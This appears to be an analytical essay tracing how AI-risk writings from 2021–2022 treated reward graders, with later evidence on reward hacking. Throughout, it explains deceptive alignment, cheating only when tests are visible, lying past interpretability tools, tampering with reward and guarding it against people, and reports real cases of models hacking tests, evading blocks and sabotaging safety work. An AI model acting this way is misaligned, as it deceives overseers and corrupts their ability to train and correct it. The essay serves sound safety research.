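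Improving the model or the tests works better. If honest solutions passed 90% of the time, the exploit would have a higher expected reward only for $p$ below about 0.03, at the same penalty. Once honest work passes more often than the exploit, cheating has a lower expected reward even without a reviewer. Tests that reject correct solutions lower the pass rate of honest work, so the faults found in the SWE-bench audits would matter in training even when they let no bad code through.

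In practice, $p$ depends on the exploit. Lynch and Rosenfeld found an AI judge highly effective at recognising reward hacking in unambiguous cases, so $p$ may be well above 0.18 for crude exploits. But a benchmark measures how well the judge detects the exploits that models happen to produce. If developers make the judge's verdict part of the reward, training will favour whichever exploits the judge misses.

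## How the deep-learning alignment paper changed its account of reward, 2022–2025

Ngo based his training process on Cotra's, and in August 2022 he kept her mixture of human and automated rewards. By the time he, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann presented the paper at ICLR in 2024, they assumed a reward learned from people in the main text and had moved automated rewards to an endnote. Several steps of the argument work with any reward, and some don't require the grader to make mistakes, but a reader who stops at the conference paper's setup will probably conclude that the argument applies only to human feedback.

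### The wording in each version

In his August 2022 report, Ngo describes training a single network to predict data and, through reinforcement learning, to perform a wide range of tasks using ordinary language and computer interfaces. Training continues until the network matches or exceeds people on most of those tasks. Ngo doesn't say how he would divide the tasks between human feedback and automated evaluations, but he discusses failures of both. He expects the argument to hold also for "a wide range of possible alternatives" to this process.

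By December 2022 the mixture had moved to endnote 6. The table gives the wording on reward in each version.

| Version | Place | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 report | Main text | "a combination of human feedback and automated evaluations" |
| December 2022 | Endnote 6 | A mixture of hard-coded and learned reward functions |
| September 2023 | Introduction | Fine-tuning by "reinforcement learning from human feedback" |
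| ICLR 2024 | Setup section | "a reward function learned from human feedback" |
| ICLR 2024 | Endnote 5 | Functions learned from human feedback "and potentially hard-coded reward functions" |
| March 2025 revision | Endnote 5 | Functions learned from human feedback "and potentially automated reward functions" |

The introduction to the conference version says that models trained on human feedback will "exploit human fallibility" to get high reward. That sentence was already in the paper in September 2023, before it appeared at ICLR. The mixture was gone from the main text even earlier, within about four months of the original report.

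Endnote 5 of the conference version is close to Ngo's original five points and again credits Cotra, but the word "potentially" makes the automated part optional. That part is also narrower, because a hard-coded reward function is a programmatic check, while the original "automated evaluations" could also include a model grader. The 2025 revision restores the broader word but keeps "potentially". None of these descriptions excludes automated rewards, whereas Cotra explicitly set aside training that used only those.

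In the conference version's setup, Ngo and colleagues also list other kinds of training to which they expect a similar analysis to apply: planning with a learned model of the environment and a learned reward function; inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behavior; and training a network to produce sequences of actions that reach a given goal. The list doesn't include training on tests or game scores, so support for extending the argument to them has to come from the argument itself, not this passage.

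### A definition without a grader

Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't correspond to "its designer's actual preferences". This definition applies whether a program or a person assigns the rewards. For example, the reward is misspecified if a test suite passes a route planner that merely returns stored answers, or if an engineer gives the same planner full marks because its code comments are well written.

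An endnote excludes *reward tampering*, in which a model interferes with the process that produces its reward, from reward misspecification. A model that could overwrite its recorded score would get a high reward under any reward function, so without this exclusion almost every function would count as misspecified. In August, Ngo had counted exploiting a bug in the training environment as misspecification, because an ideal reward function would penalise it. By this standard, code that recognises the test addresses exploits a misspecified reward, while a model that edits the test file is tampering.

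The conference version still uses automated rewards as evidence. Ngo and colleagues first observe that many agents trained on hard-coded rewards learn to hack them, sometimes by exploiting bugs. They then turn to human feedback, describing the claw that only seemed to hold a ball and language models whose text a reward model rated highly but people rated poorly. In the second example, the error was in the reward model rather than in people's judgments.

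### Profits, findings and popular software

Ngo's report described four hypothetical models that learn the wrong goal. A model trained to make money on the stock market might manipulate the market illegally. One trained to produce scientific findings might falsify data, and one trained to write software might design addictive interfaces. The fourth, trained to talk to people, might learn to value their approval and withhold unwelcome information or play down evidence of its mistakes.

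By December 2022, the paper had dropped the fourth example, its clearest case of a model pleasing people, and its main text no longer included the mixture of rewards. The example was dropped at about the time the paper's setup began to focus on human feedback.

The three remaining examples all concern results. A program can calculate a trading profit or count an application's users. Deciding whether a scientific finding is new takes more judgment, though a company could reward a crude substitute such as the number of published papers. The misconduct is also more specific in the conference version. The trading model might mislead other traders by spoofing, which means placing orders it intends to cancel. The scientific model might try analyses until one looks statistically significant, and the software model might bias the measures of user feedback.

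These examples don't fit easily with a reward function learned from human feedback, because a profit can then affect the reward only by affecting what people think of the trades. Someone who sees only the account balance would reward spoofing, as a program would, but someone who sees the orders and knows the law might penalise it. Ngo and colleagues don't say which person they mean. The examples make more sense if the profit is itself the reward, which the August mixture allowed.

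The wording of the examples changed too. In the August version, the trading model learned "to value making profitable trades" and might therefore manipulate the market. In the conference version, a model rewarded for making money "might gain the most reward" by manipulating the market. The later wording is about what the reward encourages, so it can be true whatever goal the model learns.

### Hacking a reward with situational awareness

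The introduction to the conference version argues that human feedback in particular would encourage hacking, because people reward a model both for seeming harmless and ethical and for useful outcomes. When the two conflict, a model can earn the most reward by getting the outcome in an unacceptable way and hiding how it did so. A model trained only on unit tests would not face this conflict, because tests don't reward seeming ethical, but it would face it if a reviewer also penalised visible cheating.

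Later in the paper, Ngo and colleagues describe three ways a situationally aware model might hack its reward during training. They mention human weaknesses in only one, where the model might exploit blind spots "in humans or in learned reward models". The grader the model deceives therefore needn't be a person, but this broadens the argument less than it might seem, because a reward model still counts as human feedback.

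The model might also work out whether it is training in the real world, on recorded data or in a simulation, and use this to judge which misbehaviour will reduce its reward. According to an endnote, the model can do this without long-term goals or even the ability to plan, as long as it can detect that different parts of its training reward different behaviour.

In an invented example of how this could happen with tests alone, a model can see the tests in half of its coding tasks. Honest code passes 60% of the time whether or not the model can see the tests. Code written for the tests passes 95% of the time when the model can see them, but only 20% when it has to guess what they are.

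| Behaviour | Pass rate, visible tests | Pass rate, hidden tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always written for the tests | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Written for the tests only when it can see them | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |

Training would favour the last behaviour, even though no person graded anything. Hiding half the tests makes constant cheating slightly worse than honesty, but it also rewards the model for learning when to cheat.

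Interpretability tools let researchers inspect a network's internal workings. Ngo and colleagues' third possibility is that a model identifies which lies the available tools can catch and tells only lies they would miss. Such deception requires a model that makes claims, so this possibility applies better to answering questions than to writing a program that simply passes its tests.

As a precursor, "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" cites organisms in a computer simulation that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. The example shows that selection can produce different behaviour under evaluation even in organisms with no concept of a grader, but it provides little evidence about a model that reasons about how to deceive someone.

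### Which misaligned goals need a human grader?

In August, Ngo described two broad kinds of misaligned goal that training would reinforce across many tasks. Some relate to supervision, such as producing plausible answers instead of true ones. Others are useful almost everywhere, such as making money or satisfying curiosity. Ngo and colleagues later divided the goals related to supervision into two groups, which gave them three routes. They think any one of these could be enough to produce a misaligned goal.

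If the reward is consistently misspecified, meaning wrong in the same way on many tasks, the model may learn a goal that matches the error. In the paper's example, supervisors often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, so the model learns to be as convincing as possible.

Flawed rewards can teach a model a general goal without human reviewers, but human reviewers are especially likely to teach one because their preferences carry over between tasks. A reviewer who likes confidence will probably like it in a chess commentary, a business plan and a piece of code, so the same strategy works on all three. Test suites are more likely to have unrelated gaps. If one omits empty input and another omits very large numbers, learning to exploit the first doesn't help with the second. For tests to teach a general goal, their faults need something in common. They might all use a file format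 that is easy to find, for example, or consistently fail to check anything the instructions mention only in passing. Then "make the tests pass" would be rewarded more than "do what the user asked" on nearly every task.

Ngo and colleagues support the case for this route with experiments in which researchers put examples with wrong answers into a language model's prompt. Smaller models often ignored the errors, while larger ones picked up the pattern and gave more false answers. The effect would have been the same whether a person or a program wrote the wrong answers. But the models were following a pattern in the prompt and did not learn a lasting goal from reward.

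A model may also fixate on the feedback mechanism, meaning that it comes to care about the physical process that delivers its reward. Ngo and colleagues give as examples the goals of maximising the number that a human supervisor records and minimising the loss, a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. The second goal would make sense even for a model that had never had a human supervisor.

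This route could in principle occur without any misspecification, because directly changing the reward can score highly under any reward function. Even a perfect proof checker would be vulnerable if the model could alter its output. The argument goes further than the general reading of Cotra, which requires a grader with errors, because it requires only a feedback process that the model can alter. But a model may not discover tampering, even if it would earn a high reward, and a company can protect a small proof checker more easily than a complicated software project.

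The March 2025 revision adds some evidence from simulated environments in which developers deliberately rewarded language models for milder kinds of reward hacking that did not alter the reward function. The models occasionally went on to edit the function so that it always returned a high reward, although nobody had trained them to do that.

A model can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if the two were spuriously correlated during training. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy environment, built by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent earned reward by opening boxes and needed one key for each. There were more boxes than keys during training. When keys outnumbered boxes in a later test, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

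Suppose training had ten boxes and three keys. Each key let the agent open another box, so the goals "collect keys" and "open boxes" led to nearly the same behaviour. If the agent meets three boxes and ten keys after training, seven of the keys are useless. The reward was correct throughout, and replacing it with a careful human evaluator who counted opened boxes would have changed nothing.

Ngo and colleagues apply the same idea to resources. Many real tasks require money, computing power or access, so training might reinforce acquiring resources for its own sake. Training on a wider range of tasks removes many accidental correlations, but this one is harder to remove because resources are useful for most tasks. A company that trains a model on many different software projects with unit tests would have the same problem as one that uses human ratings.

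### People as overseers

Once a model has a misaligned goal that extends into the future, it may get high reward to protect that goal, which is called *deceptive alignment*. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram by Jacob Steinhardt. Training uses a reward function $R^*$, under which the best action is $a^*$. The model uses a different internal reward $R$, under which the most immediately rewarding action is $a^R$. If it considers only immediate reward, it chooses $a^R$, and training changes it until it chooses $a^*$. If it plans ahead, it chooses $a^*$ throughout training, keeps $R$, and switches to $a^R$ when training ends.

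The argument is the same whether $R^*$ is a person's rating or a test result. It depends on training changing a model that scores badly, and on the model having learned that this happens. High reward also makes people more likely to trust and deploy the model, which creates a second incentive to score well. This second incentive requires people to decide what to deploy, but they could decide from a table of test scores without grading any answers themselves.

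Ngo and colleagues' argument depends on the simplifying assumption that training eventually stops and deployment begins, whereas the deployed copies in Cotra's scenario continue to receive rewards. In the conference paper, a model rewarded for profit learns from that reward before deployment, and the later danger comes from how its goals carry over to new situations.

### Possible reasons for the narrower setup

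Ngo and colleagues don't explain why the mixture moved to an endnote, so any explanation is conjecture. The dates don't fit well with ChatGPT as the cause, since it came out at the end of November 2022 and the mixture was already in an endnote in December. Ngo's report had also cited InstructGPT, an earlier success of human feedback. ChatGPT's success more plausibly explains the later emphasis on human feedback. Ngo and colleagues name ChatGPT in the conference version as one of the systems whose techniques they combine, and call reinforcement learning from human feedback "the cornerstone" for aligning recent leading models.

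The ICLR 2024 reviewers are even less likely to have caused a change made in 2022, but they may have influenced a smaller, later one. In the September 2023 version, the paper's second section covered reward hacking. In the conference version, the third section does, after a separate section on the technical setup whose title mentions human feedback. A reviewer or a co-author might have asked for this change.

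Ngo and colleagues say they based their analysis on "one specific story for how AGI is developed" to make reasoning about future systems less vague. They also criticise earlier writing on deep learning and AI risk, including work by Ngo and Cotra, for engaging too little with research in the field. Human feedback suited their purpose because it was familiar and they could cite experiments on it, such as findings that language models trained this way match their answers to a supervisor's stated views. These reasons don't explain why the main text couldn't have kept a short mention of automated rewards.

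They may also have changed their minds about how much automated rewards would matter. The word "potentially" fits that explanation, and so does the list of related training methods. But they moved the network's design to the same endnote as the rewards, so they seem to have shortened the whole description, not just removed the rewards from it. They also continued to cite failures of hard-coded rewards, and in 2025 they broadened the endnote's wording again.

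Finally, Ngo and colleagues may have chosen human feedback because it was the harder case for their argument, as Cotra did. In both the August report and the conference paper, human feedback avoids the most obvious mistakes of hard-coded rewards but can still fail. Cotra said her choice depended on what her readers already believed, but Ngo and colleagues give no such reason. Their wish for one concrete, familiar setup is the best-supported explanation because it is closest to a motive they state.

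## What other forecasts of 2021 and 2022 assumed about the grader

Cotra and Ngo may have been unusual in giving so much of the grading to people. We can check this against six other texts from 2021 and 2022, which range from a research agenda about objectives in general to an essay in which an AI learns the essayist's psychological flaws. Two of the six are thought experiments about cameras, which test the general reading better than anything in Cotra or Ngo.

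### Proxies of every kind

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) lists research problems instead of following one model through training. It groups them into four areas: withstanding hazards, identifying them, reducing the hazards of deployment, and alignment, which it describes as "steering" machine-learning systems. Proxy objectives belong under alignment because developers have to train on something they can specify or measure, and a system may do well on that without doing what they wanted. This can happen with a click count as easily as with a person's rating, so the paper doesn't assume a particular grader.

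Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, makes a full argument that AI could cause a catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first circulated in 2021. His argument concerns highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how having power would affect those plans. He expects such a system to seek power if its objectives are faulty, since power helps with almost any objective.

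Carlsmith's list of proxies includes hand-written objectives, simple metrics (such as clicks, profits and likes), algorithmically generated training signals, human feedback, and instructions in English. Any of them may leave out information the system needs to behave as intended in every situation. He warns against treating alignment as a problem with one particular way of shaping objectives, because the methods keep changing and "the core problem is not method-specific".

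His examples, like his list, are mixed. Besides the boat race and the claw, he mentions an agent that was rewarded for picking up apples in a simulated environment. The reward also depended on the positions of certain blocks, and the agent learned to tamper with them.

Carlsmith still thought human feedback would probably play a key role and might even be enough. But developers would have to get by with a realistic amount of supervision, capture people's preferences about behaviour they can't understand, remove the incentive to manipulate the people giving feedback, and keep their methods competitive as AI systems improved. Most of these difficulties involve people, and they explain why human feedback might fail to solve a problem that would exist without it.

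Carlsmith also describes a failure that can happen without grading errors, as with the agent that collected keys it didn't need. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, a system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. He expects this to happen more readily when feedback on the real objective is slow, because a system learns faster if it pursues some quicker sign of progress. That would apply to a long software project whose tests run only at the end.

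The step from a faulty objective to power-seeking doesn't involve a human grader either. Carlsmith illustrates this step with an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps without being rewarded for it. He treats this as a rudimentary case. It's unclear how much the agents were planning, and OpenAI seems to have designed the game to find out whether they would learn to use tools. He also admits that even when a system exploits a proxy, it's a separate question what kind of power-seeking would follow.

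In Carlsmith's argument, people still correct the systems and would lose power to them. Every step of the argument would hold even if a program did all the grading.

### A magic box and a card

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, describe a danger that exists even when the grader is never wrong. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The designers hope the agent will improve the world to raise the number.

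The agent has to work out from experience where its reward comes from. Its reward could be the number on the box (the distant cause, $\mu_{\text{dist}}$) or the number the camera sees (the near cause, $\mu_{\text{prox}}$). Both theories fit everything it has observed, because the two numbers have always matched. The agent can test them by holding up a card with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. The result will favour $\mu_{\text{prox}}$, since the reward does come through the camera. After that, the agent gets the most reward by keeping the card in place and making sure nobody removes it.

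The experiment is worth trying even if the agent thinks $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ is very unlikely, provided it cares about the long term. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to $\mu_{\text{prox}}$, $u$ the reward it normally gets per step, $T$ the number of steps it has left, and $c$ the reward it loses by experimenting if $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ is right. If the card brings a reward of 1 at every step under $\mu_{\text{prox}}$, the experiment pays when

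$$q\,T(1-u)>(1-q)\,c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{c}{c+T(1-u)}$$

If $u$ and $c$ are both 0.6, an agent with 10,000 steps left should try the card when it gives $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ a probability above about 0.015%. With five steps left, the threshold is about 23%. This is why Cohen regards short-sighted agents as one of the more promising ways to avoid the problem.

The argument depends on six assumptions. The table lists them in simplified form, with the role people play in each and a condition under which it might fail.

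| Assumption | Part played by people | When it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does | None | It never tries to work out where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | None | Training keeps it close to human behaviour |
| It has no strong built-in bias against $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ | None | It knows only a very small world, such as a chessboard |
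| An experiment that separates the two theories is possible and cheap | Operators may try to prevent it | The agent is short-sighted, or has stopped learning |
| An agent with enough possible actions can probably do whatever theory can't rule out | Operators may try to confine it | A sealed room holds the agent and its operator until the episode ends |
| An advanced agent beats a weaker one if winning is possible | They are the weaker agent | Nobody ever builds an agent that advanced |

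The assumptions include people as guards and opponents but don't require them to rate anything. The argument would apply equally if a person typed in the rating instead of the magic box providing it, because the rating would still have to travel through a keyboard, a cable and a computer's memory before reaching the agent. Cohen makes a related point that requiring a person to approve each action beforehand wouldn't change what the agent stands to gain by controlling its reward, though the agent would have to find a way to do so that looked innocent.

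This argument covers automated rewards, but the general reading doesn't quite describe it, because the magic box makes no errors. The weakness is in the path from the grader to the agent. Ngo and colleagues mean the same weakness when they describe a model fixating on the mechanism that delivers its feedback.

By this argument, some automated rewards may be safer than others. Cohen accepts that an agent which had only ever seen chessboards would probably prefer $\mu_{\text{dist}}$, because "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a much simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records who won. He expects economically useful agents to be different, because they have to understand the real world anyway and because developers will often start from a model that has already learned about it. A language model trained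 on unit tests would be one of the less safe cases, since it has already learned a great deal about computers, files and tests from text before it receives its first reward.

Another familiar item in the table's third column is the penalty for drifting from a model's starting point, which is part of the usual training formula. It keeps the model closer to the human writing it first learned from. Cohen thinks this could keep some agents from experimenting with their reward, even if their developers didn't intend it to. But he expects the method to become much less useful once agents do better than people, and developers who want the extra performance can reduce the penalty.

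### Does a trained agent want reward?

In the best-known objection, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argue that reward shapes an agent during training by strengthening whatever computation led to the reward, and that the agent need not end up wanting reward. A commenter who agreed compared the agent to a monk who can tell that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. Similarly, an agent might understand that holding up the card would fool the camera and have no interest in doing so.

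Cohen replied with the case of an agent whose operators keep giving it new video games and let it play each one 50 times. To do well, the agent seems to have no choice but to guess what brings reward and test the guess. His critics answered that it could do what people do, which is to start from ideas about what usually counts as success and adjust them to the game. Cohen thinks this amounts to the same thing, because success in these games is whatever brings reward. He also thinks that the agent's deeper reasons don't matter, just as one doesn't need to know why Edward Snowden wanted to enter the White House to predict that he would be arrested if he tried.

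This is a good answer for tasks that an agent can learn only from the reward, but it's less convincing for tasks the agent already understands. A model asked to write a route planner has been told what success is, and it can write one without any theory of where its reward comes from. Cohen expects an agent that has found reward-seeking effective in strange games to try it elsewhere and find it effective there too. This is a prediction about how habits spread, which arguments about ideal agents can't establish. It also depends on the training setup. If a company protects its training system so well that no model ever finds a way to change its score, training will never have reinforced an attempt to do so.

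The two sides disagree less about what the agent would do than about why. Pope remarked that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to prevent training from giving it values it didn't endorse. This is the kind of power-seeking Carlsmith described, and it gives an agent a reason to interfere with a test suite as well as with a person. Another criticism is that the six assumptions might show that the agent would interfere with its reward, but don't by themselves show that this would lead to a catastrophe. That seems right for an agent that can put its card in front of the camera and keep it there with little effort. A catastrophe follows only if the agent treats people as a lasting threat to its reward and finds it worthwhile to keep reducing a risk that is already small.

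### A person watching a camera

The grader also relies on a camera in a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but here the grader is a person. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building is full of sensors, and its machinery for stopping robbers is too complicated for the owner to operate.

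The AI contains a predictor that takes the camera's images and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch some of these predicted videos and judge whether they look good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The AI then searches through possible actions and carries out those that lead to a highly rated video. In this report's terms, the second model is a reward model that grades predicted outcomes.

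People can follow some of the plans, such as closing a door, but many are too complicated to follow. One of these might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted video would show a diamond on its pedestal, and anyone watching would approve the plan. More cameras are an obvious remedy, as they were in Christiano's failure story from the same year. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan may defeat every sensor and because they think it unwise to build an AI that is searching for ways to fool its owner.

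The person watching the SmartVault video would be misled by what the camera leaves out, even if they weren't vain, biased or tired. A program that recognised diamonds in pictures would make the same mistake. So the danger remains when a program replaces the person, which is the substitution used to test Cotra's argument. The SmartVault fits the general reading better than most of Cotra's own examples do, because its grader fails only for lack of information that the model has.

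Humans are harder to replace in the solution that Christiano and colleagues look for. The predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. They therefore want to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions about what is really happening. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, including clumsy attempts at tampering by a weak AI, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

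Two very different reporters could come out of this. The *direct translator* turns what the predictor knows into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and says that. Here is how each would answer the question of whether the diamond is still there, when it is gone:

| Reporter | Obvious tampering, as in training | Tampering that no person could notice |
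|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | No | No |
| Human simulator | No | Yes |

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer to every question with a reliable label, so training can't separate them "even if the human never makes a mistake". If people do make mistakes, training favours the simulator. With 50 wrong labels among 10,000 training questions, for example, the direct translator would match 9,950 labels and the human simulator all 10,000. If a diamond-recognising program had supplied the labels, the arithmetic would be the same, and training would produce a simulator of that program.

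But a person would be asking the questions, not a program. ARC describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and a diamond detector has no model of the world for the reporter to translate into. Similarly, a model can pass a faulty test suite without anyone having to understand anything, but asking the model whether its route planner really plans routes involves a person.

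*Eliciting latent knowledge* is also not a forecast in the way Cotra's scenario is. Christiano and colleagues use a kind of game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a plausible case in which it would fail. One such case is enough to reject the proposal, however unlikely it is. This approach can show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but the SmartVault example doesn't establish how often real systems would learn to simulate their graders. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic and hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

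### Pleasing an eight-year-old

Cotra published *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* in September 2021, ten months before her story about Alex. She asks the reader to imagine being an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't check references and has to rely on interviews and work trials. The candidates include Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who want to make the child happy in the short term or obey the letter of the instructions; and Schemers, who have their own plans and behave well until they have the job.

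In Cotra's analogy, the child stands for the people who train a powerful model. She describes training in general as giving the model "some kind of numerical score", without specifying where the score comes from. For powerful models, she suggests one strategy, which is to have human evaluators reward actions according to how useful they seem. A model trained this way may become a Sycophant that pursues approval single-mindedly, which is dangerous because "human evaluators are fallible".

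Her examples depend less on human judgment than this wording suggests. A financial adviser model gets approval for making its customers a lot of money, so it puts them into Ponzi schemes with apparently wonderful returns. A journalism model gets approval when many people read its articles, so it invents outrageous stories. An accounting program and a page-view counter could give these rewards. In the third example, a biotechnology model gets approval for developing vaccines quickly. It learns to release pathogens in secret, because it already understands them and can produce the countermeasures in record time. The vaccines work, but the reward was based on speed and didn't take into account where the disease came from.

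The Schemer depends even less on a human grader. In Cotra's story, a model is trained to design drugs, and early in training a better understanding of chemistry and physics nearly always helps. The model comes to care about that understanding for its own sake. Later it learns that it is in training and realises that its trainers would remove this motive if they noticed it, so it designs drugs as helpfully as it can until it is free to build particle colliders. Grading by a laboratory instrument that measured how well each drug worked could have produced the same model. This failure, called deceptive alignment, does not depend on errors by the grader.

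Cotra makes a similar point in 2021 with an invented category of objects, "thneebs". If every thneeb in the training images is red and has the same shape, a network may learn to recognize the color when the programmers meant the shape, even though every label is correct. The example resembles Carlsmith's maze, and it means that half of Cotra's argument already did not depend on who does the grading.

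Holden Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022) relies most on human psychology. Karnofsky imagines training an AI by marking its answers. He has argued on his blog that relations between men and women before agriculture seem to have been bad. In this scenario he is wrong, and the AI says so with strong evidence. If he feels defensive and marks the answer down, he trains the AI to follow the rule "Understand the human judge and their psychological flaws" and to say what the judge will believe.

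Karnofsky wants the model to answer honestly. But if he grades the answers and is wrong about 5 questions in 100, an honest model gets 95 good marks, while a model that gives the answers he believes are right gets 100. He considers having a panel of other people audit one answer in a hundred, but thinks a capable enough model would learn to please the panel too.

An answer key with 5 wrong entries in 100 would reward the same kind of rule only if the errors followed a pattern, as they would in the Church's answer key for astronomy. Karnofsky's mistakes are predictable because they come from a person with opinions, pride and a published record. His example depends on these human traits, so its grader is harder to replace than the SmartVault's owner, who only lacks a view of the room.

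But Karnofsky leaves open how much of the grading people do. In his outline of trial-and-error training, human judges "may play a significant role", especially when the goal is as vague as producing useful scientific insights. The later parts of the essay are also broader than the example. He argues that rewarding end results while leaving a system free to choose its methods will probably produce unintended aims, and that an AI with almost any ambitious aim would behave well in training for as long as it needed to. One aim he suggests is collecting "digital representations of human approval", but another is power and resources, which would be useful under any grader. He adds, without going into detail, that other known ways of developing AI seem to him to pose broadly similar risks.

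### How typical Cotra and Ngo were

| Text | Who or what grades | Programs or metrics | Is a human grader necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | No particular grader | Covered by the general problem of proxies | No |
| Carlsmith | Any source of training signals | Clicks, profits, likes, algorithmic signals | No |
| Cohen, Hutter and Osborne | A magic box, read by a camera | The entire reward in the main example | No |
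| Christiano and colleagues | People watching predicted videos, and a model of their judgments | Cameras and other sensors supply the evidence | Not for the tampering; a person is needed to ask the questions |
| Cotra, 2021 | Human evaluators | Money earned, speed, number of readers | Only where the model is after approval itself |
| Karnofsky | A human judge | Left open | Yes for the main example of deception, no for unintended aims |

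Cotra's 2022 post belongs near the bottom of this table. Her explanation of deception relies on biases and blind spots, much as Karnofsky's does, while her later steps, about controlling the reward, are closer to Cohen's. Ngo's August 2022 report belongs nearer the middle because it included automated evaluations alongside human feedback, and only some of the ways it described a bad goal arising involved a grader's mistakes. Both expected human feedback to be important, as was typical, and even Carlsmith did, though his argument doesn't depend on it.

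Cotra was unusually specific about the reward. The other writers mostly mention whichever reward suits the point they are making, and none of them sets aside fully automated reward for later, as she does in her second footnote. Carlsmith had already put such rewards on his list of proxies, and within weeks of her post, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne published an argument about a reward that no person assigns.

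Several of these texts also share authors and sources, so when they make a person the grader, they are to a large extent repeating one group's choice of example. Cotra wrote the 2021 post and co-wrote the SmartVault report with two others. Karnofsky, who published the 2021 post on his blog, calls her 2022 post the most direct inspiration for his essay and says he was largely trying to present the same ideas more accessibly. Carlsmith says his paragraph on human feedback draws heavily on something Ngo wrote in 2020. Karnofsky read Ngo's 2022 report only after drafting his essay, so the similarity between those two isn't the result of copying, but both men had learned from Cotra.

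## What reward hacking in 2024–2026 confirms or contradicts in these texts

Few of these writers' statements from 2021 and 2022 are specific enough for later events to confirm or contradict. Three in Cotra's first footnote come close: companies would train on a mixture of human and automated rewards, human feedback would be especially important, and fully automated rewards carry a high risk of misalignment. Cotra, in her story about Alex, and Ngo, in his account of training, also wrote that human feedback would reward models for pleasing and misleading people, and that models would come to understand how their graders work.

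The evidence comes partly from training and partly from evaluations, which are tests of a finished model. When a model cheats successfully in training, the reward makes it more likely to cheat again. An evaluation doesn't change the model, so cheating there directly produces only a score that is too high. A model that returns stored van routes during an evaluation has shown that it learned to cheat, but it may have learned this from a quite different reward.

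### Programs took over much of the grading

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually full account of the shift to programmatic checks. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with only rule-based rewards. A program compared the model's mathematical answers with the known results and ran test cases on its code, and another rule rewarded the right format. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share R1-Zero solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Neither people nor a network trained on their ratings graded this work, so it was the "100% automated" approach that Cotra had set aside in her second footnote.

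R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and, late in training, reward models that stood in for human preferences. According to the *Nature* version of the paper, DeepSeek used these reward models only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

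The forecast that training would mix human feedback with automated rewards was right about R1. The claim that human feedback would be especially important did less well, since DeepSeek achieved its large gain in mathematics without it. One can still defend the claim because DeepSeek needed human preferences to finish a product people would want to use. But making a capable model more appealing is a smaller role than Cotra seems to have meant when she expected much of Alex's reward to come from human evaluations. DeepSeek is only one company, however, and the large American developers disclose much less about how much of each kind of reward they use.

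DeepSeek also trusted automated rewards more than learned preference rewards, whereas Cotra thought that adding human feedback improved on fully automated signals. DeepSeek limited its preference rewards because a model could exploit them too easily. The two judged rewards by different standards, because DeepSeek wanted training to keep working and Cotra was worried about what the trained model would do.

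### When training rewards the exploit

Hacking of automated rewards during training is now well documented. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the written reasoning of OpenAI models as they decided to cheat on coding tests in training. One model reasoned about the simplest way past the tests and concluded "Let's hack." The survey also reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the actions its coding agents were using to cheat, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

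These cases confirm that programs can reward the wrong thing, which was already accepted in 2022. Cotra mentioned misalignment in a footnote, but her post leaves open whether a model that learned to game tests would learn anything worse. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on Anthropic production coding environments that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to behave worse in evaluations unrelated to passing coding tests. When given a codebase for AI safety research to work on, it attempted sabotage in 12% of cases. Rogero lists deception and disruption of monitoring among the other effects.

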